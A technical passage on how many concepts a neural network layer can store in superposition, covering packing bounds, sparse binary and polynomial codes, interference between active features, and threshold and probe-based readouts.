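Before the move, each vector has squared length 1 and each pair is a squared distance of 2 apart, so their inner product is 0. Afterwards, the inner product lies between −2ε and 2ε. Solving n ≈ (ln m)/ε² for m again gives an exponential in nε².

### Alon's upper limit

The number of directions cannot grow much faster than this. If every absolute cosine is below ε, the Gram matrix is nearly an identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and small numbers elsewhere. An identity matrix of size m has rank m, but this matrix has rank at most n. Alon (2009), in *Perturbed Identity Matrices Have High Rank*, proves lower limits on the rank of such matrices. In the form that Garg and colleagues use, for ε between 1/√m and 1/2,

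n ≥ c × ln m / (ε² ln(1/ε)),

where c is a constant. It follows that m is at most exp(nε² ln(1/ε)/c). The exponent for random directions is nε²/4, so random directions are close to optimal except for a factor of about ln(1/ε) in the exponent and the constant.

The technique behind Welch's stronger bounds leads to the same limit. Raising each entry of the Gram matrix to a large enough power t makes the square of every off-diagonal entry less than 1/m. The squared entries then sum to less than 2m, so the Cauchy–Schwarz step gives a rank of at least m²/(2m) = m/2. The rank is also at most C(n + t − 1, t), so this binomial coefficient must be at least m/2, which requires n to satisfy an inequality of Alon's form.

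The constants in this derivation are very loose. For n = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, it rules out only sets of more than roughly 10²²⁰ directions. The upper and lower limits therefore agree only on how the count grows, and they provide little information about the exact capacity of a particular layer.

### Random binary codewords

Unlike the random directions above, sparse binary codewords have no negative entries, which makes near-orthogonality harder to achieve. The number of neurons b that two random codewords share follows the hypergeometric distribution:

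P(b) = C(K, b) × C(n − K, K − b) / C(n, K).

The numerator is the overlap count from Ahmad and Hawkins, and the denominator is the number of possible codewords. The same formula gives the probability of finding b marked balls among K drawn without replacement from an urn of n balls, K of them marked.

For n = 50 and K = 5, two random codewords share more than one neuron with probability 7.2%. The union bound therefore guarantees only 5 codewords with pairwise overlaps of at most one, although 10 fit with no overlap. The bound guarantees more codewords in larger layers. For n = 1,024 and K = 20, the probability of sharing ten or more neurons is less than 1 in 10¹³, as given earlier, so the layer can hold about 4.5 million codewords with every cosine below 0.5. The same layer could hold at least 6 × 10²⁷ dense random directions at that tolerance.

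### The Johnson bound

Counting pairs of neurons showed that at most 122 codewords of 5 neurons among 50 can pairwise share one neuron or fewer. The Johnson bound lowers this limit to 120 by first counting the codewords that include a given neuron. These codewords cannot share any other neuron, so each needs its own 4 of the remaining 49, and there are at most 12 of them. Adding up this count over all 50 neurons gives at most 600. That total counts each codeword 5 times, once for each of its neurons, so there are at most 120 codewords.

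If codewords may share up to λ neurons, the same reasoning repeats λ times. Amini and Marvasti (2009), in *Deterministic Construction of Binary, Bipolar and Ternary Compressed Sensing Matrices*, give the general form:

m ≤ ⌊(n/K) ⌊((n − 1)/(K − 1)) ⌊ … ⌊(n − λ)/(K − λ)⌋ … ⌋⌋⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. They take it from research on optical networks, in which every user has a binary signature. Optical signals can't be negative, so designers of these networks face the same restriction as a code for neurons with ReLU. For n = 50 and K = 5 the bound gives the following limits.

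| Neurons two codewords may share | Largest cosine | Limit on codewords |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 120 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1,960 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 45,080 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2,118,760 |

The last row is every possible codeword. Amini and Marvasti caution that a code doesn't necessarily reach the bound for the other rows.

For 120 directions in 50 dimensions, the Welch bound is a coherence of 0.108, about half of the 0.2 in the table. Binary codewords with K above 1 cannot attain the Welch bound because they never form a tight frame. Like the six codewords of the four-neuron layer, they have too much squared length along the direction in which all neurons are equally active. When m codewords are scaled to length 1, their squared lengths along this direction add up to mK/n, whereas a tight frame's would add up to m/n.

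### A code from polynomials

In 1964 Kautz and Singleton published a method for listing codewords explicitly, which the counting arguments don't do (*Lectures on Designing Screening Experiments*, 2014). DeVore later used essentially the same method for compressed sensing, and *Compressed Sensing Using Binary Matrices of Nearly Optimal Dimensions* (2018) credits him with the first binary matrix proven to work for this purpose.

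Take 121 neurons and arrange them in 11 blocks of 11. Number the blocks from 0 to 10, and number the neurons within each block from 0 to 10 as well. Each concept gets a polynomial of degree below 3,

f(x) = a + bx + cx²,

with coefficients from 0 to 10 and all arithmetic modulo 11, so that 11 counts as 0 and 12 as 1. In block x, the codeword switches on neuron f(x) and no other.

For f(x) = x², the active neurons in blocks 0 to 10 are

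0, 1, 4, 9, 5, 3, 3, 5, 9, 4, 1.

For g(x) = 3 + 2x they are

3, 5, 7, 9, 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 1.

Both codewords use neuron 9 in block 3 and neuron 1 in block 10. They share two neurons, so their cosine is 2/11, or about 0.18.

Two different codewords share at most two neurons. Their polynomials agree in block x exactly when their difference is zero there, and that difference is itself a polynomial of degree below 3. Arithmetic modulo a prime allows division by any number except zero, so, as with ordinary numbers, a nonzero polynomial of degree below 3 has at most two roots. Each of the three coefficients can take 11 values, which gives 11³ = 1,331 codewords, each with 11 of the 121 neurons. *On the Optimality of the Kautz-Singleton Construction in Probabilistic Group Testing* (Inan, Kairouz and colleagues, 2018) describes the same procedure as taking a codeword f(0), f(1), … of a Reed–Solomon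 code, a standard error-correcting code, and turning each value into a block with a single 1.

*Explicit RIP Matrices in Compressed Sensing from Algebraic Geometry* (2015) shows that every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, which is 121 in this code. Counting the roots of all possible differences gives the exact distribution of overlaps between codewords.

| Neurons shared with a given codeword | Polynomial code | Random codewords |
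|---|---|---|
| 0 | 560 others (42.1%) | 33.4% |
| 1 | 220 others (16.5%) | 40.4% |
| 2 | 550 others (41.4%) | 20.0% |
| 3 or more | none | 6.2% |

The average overlap is about one neuron in both columns. The polynomial code has no pairs that share three or more neurons, whereas 1,331 random codewords would include about 55,000 such pairs.

The Welch lower bound on the largest cosine similarity among 1,331 directions in 121 dimensions is 0.087, less than half of the polynomial code's 0.18. Most of this gap exists because the codewords must be sparse and binary. The Johnson bound allows at most 1,716 codewords with 11 neurons each and overlaps of at most 2, and the polynomial code has 78% of that number. Amini and Marvasti prove that this percentage approaches 100% as the field grows, provided the degree stays small compared with the square root of the field size.

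Halving the cosine to 1/11 would limit the code to polynomials of degree below 2, of which there are only 121. The 11 blocks can also serve as codewords, since each shares exactly one neuron with every polynomial and none with another block, bringing the total to 132. According to a formula in *Deterministic Construction of RIP Matrices in Compressed Sensing from Constant Weight Codes* (2015), 132 is the maximum for binary codewords of this kind. The same paper mentions matrices with 121 rows, 1,331 columns and a coherence of 1/11, which must therefore have entries other than 0 and 1.

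For any prime or prime power q, polynomials of degree below r over the field of q elements give qʳ codewords, each using q of q² neurons, with cosines of at most (r − 1)/q. A layer of 4,096 neurons corresponds to q = 64, and r = 7 then gives 64⁷, or about 4.4 × 10¹², codewords with cosines of at most 0.094. That is far more than the 28,000 directions that the union bound guarantees at ε = 0.1, or the 196 million that remain after deletion. So a sparse binary code need not be worse than dense random directions when the tolerance is tight.

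The polynomial code loses its advantage over random directions as the tolerance or the layer grows. At ε = 0.2 it has 3 × 10²³ codewords, while random directions with deletion reach about 9 × 10³⁴. For a fixed tolerance, the exponent of the count grows like √n × ln n for the polynomial code and like n for random directions. The polynomial method is still competitive with other explicit constructions. *Compressed sensing matrices from orthogonal spaces over finite fields of odd characteristic* (2026) compares DeVore's matrices with new ones and finds that, for similar numbers of columns, DeVore's need substantially fewer rows, but some of the new matrices offer stronger recovery guarantees.

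### Directions from binary labels

The forum post *Binary encoding as a simple explicit construction for superposition* gives a simpler way to construct dense directions. With n neurons, each of 2ⁿ concepts gets a different number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, written in n bits. Replacing every 0 with −1 and dividing by √n turns these bits into a direction of length 1. With four neurons, concept 5 is written 0101 and has the direction (−1, 1, −1, 1)/2.

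Two random labels agree in about half of their bits, so their cosine is typically around 1/√n. With 50 neurons there are 2⁵⁰ directions, or about 10¹⁵, and the typical cosine is 0.14. But each label has n neighbours that differ from it in a single bit, and its cosine with each is 1 − 2/n, or 0.96 for n = 50. Each label also has an opposite, with every bit reversed, and their cosine is −1. The coherence is therefore 1, so this code satisfies no useful tolerance even though almost all of its pairs are nearly orthogonal.

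The post acknowledges the one-bit neighbours and proposes concatenating several unrelated labels for each concept. With R labels, the code uses Rn neurons and the typical cosine falls to 1/√(Rn). Two concepts that differ by one bit in one labelling will usually differ in about half the bits of the next. If the labels are random, the code is essentially the random-sign construction. By the union bound, guaranteeing that all 2ⁿ concepts have pairwise absolute cosines of at most 0.1 takes about 280 labels per concept.

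Choosing the labels carefully reduces the number of neurons needed. Amini and Marvasti note that two labels of n bits that differ in l places have a cosine of (n − 2l)/n, which is small when l is close to n/2. They take labels from BCH codes, a family of error-correcting codes with a guaranteed minimum number of differences, and keep one label from each opposite pair. One standard BCH code has 32,768 labels of 127 bits, any two of which differ in at least 55 places. Keeping half of them gives 16,384 directions on 127 neurons, with no absolute cosine above 17/127, or 0.13. The polynomial code has 1,331 codewords on 121 neurons, with a limit of 0.18. The BCH code fits more directions under a lower limit by using every neuron for every concept and allowing negative values.

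### From pairs to sums

All of these counts compare codewords two at a time, but a layer has to represent sums of them. Small overlaps help prevent a sum from covering every neuron of an absent concept. In the polynomial code, each active codeword covers at most 2 of an absent concept's 11 neurons, so five active codewords leave at least one uncovered. *Sparse Combinatorial Group Testing* (2017) gives the general form of this guarantee.

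With more concepts active, the code has the same ambiguity as the four-neuron layer, where three pairs of disjoint codewords all add up to 1111. The 11 constant polynomials, f(x) = 0 to f(x) = 10, have pairwise disjoint codewords that together switch on each of the 121 neurons exactly once. The same is true of x, x + 1, …, x + 10, and of any other family of 11 polynomials that differ only in the constant term. There are 121 such families, so the layer has identical activations for 121 sets of 11 concepts, no two of which share a concept.

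## How many concepts can be active at once before interference causes errors?

The collisions in the polynomial code occur only when the codewords of 11 active concepts exactly fill the layer, and most sets of 11 don't do this. The number of concepts that can be active at once therefore depends on whether a readout must succeed on every set or only on nearly all of them.

Both numbers are simple to work out for a matched readout that classes a concept as present if its reading is above a threshold. Suppose every direction has length 1 and every active concept has strength 1. The reading for concept i is then

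wᵢ · a = xᵢ + Σⱼ xⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ), with the sum over all j ≠ i.

The first term is the signal, which is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The second term is the interference from the other active concepts. Shi and colleagues add a third term for anything in the activations that the features do not account for, such as noise.

With a threshold of ½, the readout makes an error only if interference pushes the reading of an absent concept above ½ or pulls that of a present one down to ½ or below. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* points out that the readings of absent concepts need not be close to zero, as long as they don't exceed ½. Noise adds to the interference, so the two together must stay within these limits.

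In the worst case, the interference is kμ, where μ is the coherence, so the readout cannot fail if k is below 1/(2μ).

Typical interference is much smaller than the worst case because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. If k concepts are active and their cosines are independent, the variances add up to k/n, so the interference has a standard deviation of about √(k/n). Quadrupling the number of active concepts therefore doubles the typical interference but quadruples the worst-case interference.

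In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) derive the exact distribution of the readings of absent concepts when directions have normally distributed entries. Given the length |a| of the activation vector, these readings are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation |a|/√n. Since k nearly orthogonal directions of length 1 add up to a vector of length about √k, the standard deviation is again about √(k/n).

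### A million concepts on 4,096 neurons

In a layer with n = 4,096 neurons, m = 1,000,000 concepts in random directions and a threshold of ½, k = 100 active concepts produce interference with a standard deviation of √(100/4,096) = 0.156. The threshold is then 3.2 standard deviations above zero, a level that a normal variable exceeds with probability 0.00069. For each input, the readout therefore classes about 690 of the 999,900 absent concepts as present. About seven out of eight concepts it classes as present are absent.

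Missed concepts are much rarer, at about one in every 15 inputs, because only 100 concepts are present to begin with.

To keep false readings rare, the error probability for a single concept must be well below one in a million. The probability that a normal variable exceeds t standard deviations is less than exp(−t²/2). Here t = ½ / √(k/n), so t²/2 = n/(8k), and the expected number of false readings is less than m × exp(−n/(8k)). This is at most 1 if

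k ≤ n / (8 ln m) = 4,096 / (8 × 13.8) ≈ 37.

| Active concepts | Standard deviation of interference | False readings per input |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.070 | 0.0000004 |
| 37 | 0.095 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.110 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 690 |
| 200 | 0.221 | 11,800 |

As k increases, false readings go from rare to numerous within a narrow range. Li and colleagues prove that this transition becomes sharp in large layers. All m readings are correct on almost every input if n is slightly above 8k ln m, but almost every input produces an error if n is slightly below that threshold.

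The factor 8 ln m in the limit k < n/(8 ln m) is necessary because a million readings must all stay below ½ at once. A mistaken argument gives the same formula. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma suggests that one can keep all cosines below about √(8 ln m / n), and the argument treats this upper limit as the typical cosine. Interference is then √(8k ln m / n), which is below 1 when k is less than n/(8 ln m). The typical cosine is actually only 1/√n, so interference for a typical concept stays below the signal as long as k is below n.

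The formula also applies only to random directions. For 100 concepts on 100 neurons, it gives k = 2.7, but if the directions were orthogonal, all 100 could be active at once without interference.

### Where to put the threshold

At a threshold of ½, the readout is as likely to mistake a given absent concept for an active one as it is to miss a given active concept. Far more concepts are absent than active, so most errors are false positives. With 100 active concepts, raising the threshold to 0.7 cuts false positives from 690 to about 4, but the readout then misses about 3 of the 100.

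Li and colleagues calculate that the best threshold lowers the required number of neurons from 8k ln m to about

n = 2k (√(ln k) + √(ln m))².

In the example, this allows about 61 active concepts instead of 37, with a threshold near 0.65. If ln k is very small compared with ln m, the requirement approaches 2k ln m, a quarter of the original. They also prove that, in large layers below this size, every readout that uses only the concept's own direction makes many errors, so any further gain requires a readout that also uses other concepts' directions.

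A neural network can implement the threshold as a negative bias followed by ReLU. Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse the formula ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the columns of W are the feature directions, x lists which concepts are present, and b contains one bias per concept. Wx is the activation vector, and multiplying it by Wᵀ gives all the matched readings. The bias lowers each reading so that ReLU sets those below the threshold to zero. The readout succeeds if the outputs are nonzero for exactly the concepts that are present.

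For random inputs, they let each concept be active independently with probability p, so k = pm concepts are active on average. With directions of length 1, their bias is

bᵢ = −½ − p Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ), with the sum over all j ≠ i.

The sum, including the factor p, is the average interference that concept i receives. Subtracting it centres the interference on zero, and the remaining −½ puts the threshold halfway between the values for an absent and a present concept. If all the directions add up to zero, the bias simplifies to −½ + k/m, which is almost exactly −½ when few concepts are active.

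Binary codewords have no negative entries, so their interference doesn't average to zero and the threshold must be corrected for it. Suppose each concept uses K = 20 of the 4,096 neurons, with codewords scaled to length 1. The average cosine between two codewords is 20/4,096, so 100 active concepts produce an average interference of 100 × 20/4,096 = 0.49. A threshold of ½ would give false readings for nearly 40% of absent concepts. Adding the average interference raises the threshold to 0.99 and reduces false readings to about 2,600 per input. Dense directions give only 690, because the overlaps of sparse codewords have a longer upper tail.

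Ivanitskiy and colleagues then prove a guarantee for tight frames. All m readings are correct with probability at least 1 − ε if

k ≤ n × (1 / (8 ln(2m/ε)) − μ/6).

When the coherence μ is much smaller than 1/ln m, on the order of n/log m concepts can therefore be active at once, as in the estimate above.

The guarantee is stricter than the normal approximation. For the example layer and ε = 0.01, it would allow about 16 active concepts if the coherence were 0.0156, the Welch bound. A million random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a coherence of about 0.11, which makes the right-hand side negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. For a million random directions, the theorem applies only in layers of more than about 32,000 neurons. The readout may still work in smaller layers, because the proof uses Bernstein's inequality, which allows for the largest overlap even if that overlap rarely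 matters.

### Every set of active concepts

A readout that works on almost every input may still fail on particular ones. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find an exact condition for ReLU(WᵀWx + b) to work on every set of up to k active concepts. For each concept, they add its k largest positive cosines with other concepts to the absolute values of its k − 1 most negative ones. A suitable bias exists if and only if this total is below 1 for every concept.

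The condition follows from two extreme inputs. When the concept is absent, its reading can be as high as the sum of its k largest positive cosines, so the threshold must be at least that high. When the concept is present, at most k − 1 others can be active, and they can lower its reading to 1 minus the sum of the magnitudes of their negative cosines, so the threshold must be below that value. Such a threshold exists only if the two sums add up to less than 1.

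The three colour directions are 120 degrees apart, so their pairwise cosines are −½ and each active colour lowers the readout of the others by ½. With up to k = 2 colours equally active, an active colour has a readout of at least 1 − ½ = ½ and an inactive one has at most 0, so a threshold can separate them. With k = 3, each active colour's readout falls to 1 − ½ − ½ = 0, and the readout fails because the three equal colours cancel to zero.

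Equiangular tight frames, which attain the Welch bound, usually have cosines of both signs. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use one with 50 directions in 25 dimensions, where the cosine between any two directions is 1/7 or −1/7. With three active concepts, interference can raise the readout of an inactive concept by up to 3/7 and lower that of an active concept by up to 2/7. These sum to 5/7, which is below 1, so a threshold can always separate active concepts from inactive ones. With four, the sum is 4/7 + 3/7 = 1, so the guarantee covers at most three active concepts. The readout can still succeed with more, and the paper gives an example with six active concepts and a threshold of 6/7.

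For any real equiangular tight frame with more than n + 1 directions, the limit is ⌊⌈1/μ⌉ / 2⌋, which is about √n / 2 when m is much larger than n. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, this formula gives a limit of 32, although no such frame exists, because 1/μ would be 64.1 and it would have to be an odd integer.

For directions with random normal entries, the paper proves a lower limit of order √(n/log m) and an upper limit of order √n. In the example layer these are 2 and 215, a range too wide to be much use. The coherence of 0.11 gives a slightly better guarantee of four active concepts, since 4 × 0.11 is below ½.

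Eight active concepts can be enough to cause a false reading if their directions are the closest to that of an absent concept. Their cosines with that direction are typically between 0.068 and 0.076 and add up to an estimated 0.56, which exceeds the readout's threshold of ½. When 37 randomly chosen concepts are active, a false reading occurs in only about one in 14 inputs.

The two cases differ because a random set hardly ever consists of the closest directions. The layer has about 2.5 × 10⁴³ sets of eight concepts, and in most of them the overlaps with a given absent concept are small and have mixed signs, so the interference grows like √k. Li and colleagues note that an adversary who knows the directions can choose active concepts that all point towards the same absent one, which makes the interference grow like k.

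The limit that matters in practice depends on whether concepts that are active together have similar directions. If they tend to, the random estimate is too optimistic, even without an adversary.

### Combining codewords by OR

With binary codewords, interference also depends on how the codewords are combined when several active concepts share a neuron. They can be summed, so that the neuron's activation increases with each of those concepts, or combined with OR, so that the neuron is on if at least one active concept uses it.

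The matched readout then counts how many of a concept's K neurons are on. With a threshold of K, it never misses an active concept, because all K of that concept's neurons are on regardless of which other concepts are active. The only possible error is a false match, in which the active concepts together turn on all K neurons of an inactive one.

Ahmad and Hawkins (2016), in *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations?*, calculate the probability of a false match for random codewords. One active concept leaves a given neuron off with probability 1 − K/n, and k concepts leave it off with probability (1 − K/n)ᵏ. Treating the K neurons of an absent concept as independent gives

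probability of a false match = (1 − (1 − K/n)ᵏ)ᴷ.

The same formula gives the error rate of a Bloom filter, a data structure that records a set of items in a row of bits. Adding an item switches on K bits, and a program tests whether an item is in the set by checking that all K of its bits are on. The test can wrongly report that an item is in the set, but it never misses one that was added.

For n = 1,024, K = 2 and k = 20, each neuron is on with probability 1 − (1 − 2/1,024)²⁰ = 0.0383. Both neurons of an absent concept are on with probability 0.0383² = 0.00147, or about 1 in 680, the figure Ahmad and Hawkins gave in 2015. The table covers other values of K.

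| Neurons per concept (K) | Neurons on with 20 active concepts | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 1 in 680 |
| 5 | 9% | 1 in 142,000 |
| 10 | 18% | 1 in 31 million |
| 20 | 33% | 1 in 5.4 billion |
| 34 | 49% | 1 in 32 billion |
| 100 | 87% | 1 in 900,000 |
| 200 | 99% | 1 in 14 |

A larger codeword is harder to cover by accident, but larger codewords also switch on more of the layer. The best size turns on about half of the neurons, which happens near K = n ln 2 / k.

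A threshold of K does not tolerate faulty neurons, but lowering it makes false matches more likely. For K = 20 and 20 active concepts on 1,024 neurons, Ahmad and Hawkins put the chance of a false match at 1 in 123 million for a threshold of 19, 1 in 4 million for 18 and about 1 in 15,000 for 16. Adding neurons can offset this increase. Doubling the layer to 2,048 neurons lowers the chance at a threshold of 18 to 1 in 223 billion.

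Combining the same codewords with OR instead of addition produces far fewer false readings. In the layer with 4,096 neurons, K = 20 and 100 active concepts, a sum produces about 2,600 false readings at a threshold of 20 neurons, because a neuron that three concepts share counts three times. OR counts it once, which reduces the expected number to about 0.006. With K = 24 and OR, the layer can have 119 active concepts at the same rate of false readings as 37 concepts in random dense directions with a threshold of ½. But this comparison assumes that no neuron fails, and OR discards how strongly each concept is present.

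Ahmad and Hawkins assume random codewords and acknowledge that correlated activity makes overlaps more likely than their equations predict. They expect sparse codes to tolerate some correlation but leave other distributions to future work.

### Errors that carry over to later layers

A deep network may read its features and write them in new directions many times, so errors too small to matter in one layer can accumulate. Suppose a layer with 37 active concepts reads all million concepts and, without applying a threshold, writes the readings into the next layer in new random directions. A typical inactive concept then has a strength of around 0.095 instead of zero. The squared strengths of all the inactive concepts add up to about 9,000, compared with 37 for the active ones. The interference in the next layer therefore has a standard deviation of about √(9,070/4,096) = 1.5, which is larger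 than the signal of 1.

A threshold at every layer keeps interference from adding up by setting small readings to zero. A layer that copies its activations forward unchanged doesn't need a threshold, because it creates no new interference.

ReLU with a negative bias removes errors from absent concepts but not from present ones. In the model of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, a present concept with interference e has an output of ½ + e. Doubling this to bring the strength back to about 1 gives 1 + 2e, which also doubles the error. Their guarantee for estimating strengths is therefore stricter, and halving the permitted error cuts the number of concepts that can be active to a quarter or less.

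If every layer repeats this step with new random directions, the standard deviation of the error in a present concept's strength grows from 0.19 after the first readout to 0.42 after the second. The third readout misses roughly one in eight of the concepts that are present. To stop this growth, the output has to level off above the threshold, so that readings of 0.9 and 1.1 both become 1. The difference between two ReLUs can do this, but it requires a second ReLU for each concept.

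## How far can a better readout reduce interference?

The matched readout uses only a concept's own direction. A readout that also uses the other directions removes some of the interference, and a nonlinear readout can remove more.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues compare a ReLU readout with a linear one in a layer with a single dimension, where two features point in opposite directions. The activation is a = x₁ − x₂, and each feature is independently present, with strength 1, on a fraction p of inputs.

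The ReLU readout estimates x₁ as ReLU(a) and x₂ as ReLU(−a). If only the first feature is present, a = 1 and the estimates are 1 and 0, which is correct. The estimates are wrong only when both features are present, because the features cancel and both estimates are 0. This happens on a fraction p² of inputs, and each feature then has a squared error of 1, so the total expected error is 2p². A layer that stored only the first feature and always estimated the second as 0 would have an expected error of p. For p = 0.01, sharing the dimension reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

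With these estimates, sharing is better whenever p is below ½. If both layers use the best possible estimates instead, sharing is better for every p except ½, where the two tie.

The best linear readout estimates x₁ as p + a/2. For rare features, the estimate is about ½ when only x₁ is present and about −½ when only x₂ is. The readout explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, because x₁ and x₂ contribute equally to the variance of a. The ReLU readout explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, or 99% for p = 0.01. The linear readout's total error is p(1 − p), the same as storing one feature and estimating the other by its average, so sharing a between the two features reduces the total error only with the ReLU.

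The linear readout estimates feature strengths poorly but detects features well. If at most one feature is present, testing whether a exceeds ½ detects the first feature without error, and testing whether −a exceeds ½ does the same for the second.

### Probe vectors and feature directions

A linear readout doesn't have to use a feature's own direction. With a probe vector bᵢ, the reading is

bᵢ · a = xᵢ (bᵢ · wᵢ) + Σⱼ xⱼ (bᵢ · wⱼ), with the sum over all j ≠ i.

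The reading is exact if bᵢ has an inner product of 1 with its own feature's direction and 0 with all the others. The formula does not include the inner products between feature directions.

Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy" in two dimensions. "Cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. A text with strength 1 for "cat" and 0.5 for "happy" has the activations (1.3, 0.4). The matched readout gives 1.3 for "cat" and 1.1 for "happy", which are both too high. The probe vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) give exactly 1 and 0.5, because each is orthogonal to the other feature's direction.

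Exact probes are more sensitive to noise than probes of length 1. Both have length 1.25, so noise in the activations affects their readings 1.25 times as much. If the two directions had a cosine of 0.99, the factor would be 7.1.

The probe (1, −1, 0, 0) also removes the ghost piano from the four-neuron layer if dog (1100), car (0011) and piano (1010) are the only concepts in use. It gives 1 for a piano and 0 for a dog, a car or both. Exact probes for every feature exist only if no feature's direction is a weighted sum of the others, so a layer of n neurons can have exact probes for all its features only if it has at most n of them.

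With more features than neurons, the readings can only be approximate, but the feature directions can still be strongly correlated. Garg and colleagues prove this with a construction. A simpler variant starts with nearly orthogonal directions of length 1 that serve as their own probes, and adds two neurons, A and B. Every feature direction gets a 3 on A and a 0 on B, and every probe gets a 0 on A and a 3 on B. The new entries add zero to the inner product between any probe and any direction, so all the readings stay the same. But any two feature directions now have a cosine of about 0.9, and each has a cosine of only 0.1 with its own probe.

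Accurate linear readings therefore require a feature's direction to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' probe vectors, but not necessarily to their directions. This distinction disappears only if the vectors are short and the readings accurate. If no direction or probe is longer than 1 and every reading is within 0.1 of the true strength, the paper's bounds imply that each feature's direction has a cosine of at least 0.9 with its own probe. The directions of two features can still have a cosine of up to 0.55 with each other.

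Sparse autoencoders have separate encoder and decoder weights for each feature, and researchers have disagreed about which set gives the feature's "true" direction. In this framework a feature has both a direction, which corresponds to its decoder weights, and a probe, which corresponds to its encoder weights.

### The pseudoinverse readout

The pseudoinverse is a standard way to choose all the probes together. It multiplies the activations by the inverse of the frame operator WWᵀ and then takes inner products with the feature directions. The inverse shrinks the activations most along the directions where the features have the most squared length.

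For the six codewords of the four-neuron layer, this is the direction in which all neurons are equally active. Applying the inverse to "dog" (1100) and rescaling so that a dog gives a reading of 1 produces the probe (½, ½, −¼, −¼). The neurons that "dog" doesn't use get negative weights, as in the earlier correction for codewords with no negative entries.

| Probe for "dog" | Dog | Car | Piano, tree, boat or lamp | Sum of squared interference |
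|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, (½, ½, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | ½ each | 1 |
| Pseudoinverse, (½, ½, −¼, −¼) | 1 | −½ | ¼ each | ½ |

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* shows that no other probe with a reading of 1 for its own feature has a smaller sum. The minimum is 1/hᵢ − 1, where

hᵢ = wᵢᵀ (WWᵀ)⁻¹ wᵢ

is the feature's leverage. The leverages of all m features add up to n, and the total interference is smallest when they are equal. Each of the six codewords has a leverage of 4/6, so together they reach the lowest total possible for six features in four dimensions. Some errors remain, because a dog and a car together still produce the activations 1111, which give all six concepts a reading of ½.

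The pseudoinverse helps much less when the directions are already evenly spread, as in a tight frame. The frame operator is then m/n times the identity matrix, so the pseudoinverse divides every matched reading by m/n. Shi and colleagues calculate that this lowers the total squared error from m(m − n)/n to m − n for uncorrelated features with mean 0 and variance 1. But it shrinks correct readings and interference by the same factor, so if the threshold is scaled by that factor too, the decisions don't change. For a million features in a tight frame of 4,096 dimensions, the error falls from 243 million to 995,904, which is only slightly below the 1,000,000 from estimating every strength as zero.

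Comparing interference requires calibrated readouts, in which every probe reads 1 for its own feature. When *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* dropped this requirement and minimised interference alone, all 36 optimisation runs drove the readout towards zero.

For calibrated readouts, the paper also proves a lower limit on the average error. If k randomly chosen concepts are active with strength 1, the mean squared error per concept is at least

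k(m − k)(m − n) / (nm(m − 1)),

which is close to k/n when m is much larger than n and k. With 37 of a million concepts active on 4,096 neurons, the root-mean-square error of any calibrated linear readout is at least 0.0948. The matched readout with random directions has 0.0950, so a better choice of probes could reduce the typical error by only about 0.2%.

A poor code can also reach this limit. If two copies of a local code share the same neurons, so that every neuron represents two concepts, all the leverages equal ½ and the average interference is as low as possible, but no readout can determine which of a neuron's two concepts is present.

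### What one linear map can guarantee

Average error is a poor guide to the error on the worst sets of active features. Garg and colleagues ask how many neurons a layer needs for one fixed set of probes to read all m features to within ε, whenever at most k features are active and their strengths lie between −1 and 1. They call being readable in this way linear accessibility, as distinct from linear representation, which requires only that the activations be a weighted sum of feature directions.

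Their upper bound says that a number of neurons of order k² log m / ε² is enough. The proof uses the matched readout and directions with a coherence below ε/k. This keeps the worst-case interference, kμ, below ε. By the union bound from the packing argument, random signs reach this coherence with about

n = 4k² ln m / ε²

neurons. For a million features, k = 37 and ε = ½, this is about 303,000. For fixed k and ε, the number of features still grows exponentially with n.

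Their lower bound says that n must be at least of order

(k² / log k) × log(m/k),

whatever the directions and probes, provided that ε is greater than √5 × k^(3/2) / √m. For a million features, this condition allows any tolerance above 0.071 when k = 10, but only tolerances above 0.503 when k = 37. Shi and colleagues state the result more narrowly, for a fixed ε below ½, k between 2 and the order of log m, and sufficiently large m.

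The proof of the lower bound uses the m-by-m table of inner products between probes and feature directions, which has rank at most n. Showing that some directions must be similar would not be enough, because correlated directions are harmless with suitable probes. Two features interfere here if either one's probe has an inner product larger than ε/k, in absolute value, with the other's direction. If n is too small, Alon's bound implies that any group of m/(4k + 1) features contains an interfering pair. For a million features and k = 10, that means any group of about 24,390.

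This implies a minimum number of interfering pairs by Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links. The minimum is high enough that at least one probe has large inner products with 2k other features. At least k of those inner products have the same sign. If k of the corresponding features are active together at full strength, their interference adds up to more than k × ε/k = ε, which breaks the guarantee.

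Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to binary concepts, where a concept's reading only has to be above a threshold when the concept is present and at or below it when the concept is absent. The same argument works with interference larger than 1/k, because k positive contributions of that size push the reading of an absent concept above 1, the reading of a concept that is present on its own. A similar argument covers negative contributions. The theorem requires k < √m, but the proof as written requires k²(4k + 1) < m, which allows k up to 62 for a million concepts.

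Adding a bias and an activation function such as ReLU doesn't change the result. An increasing function keeps readings in the same order, so if its output separates present from absent concepts, a threshold on the linear reading does too. In the example of two opposite features, ReLU greatly improved the estimated strengths but didn't increase the number of features that can be active, because a threshold could already detect either feature on its own and no readout can detect both at once.

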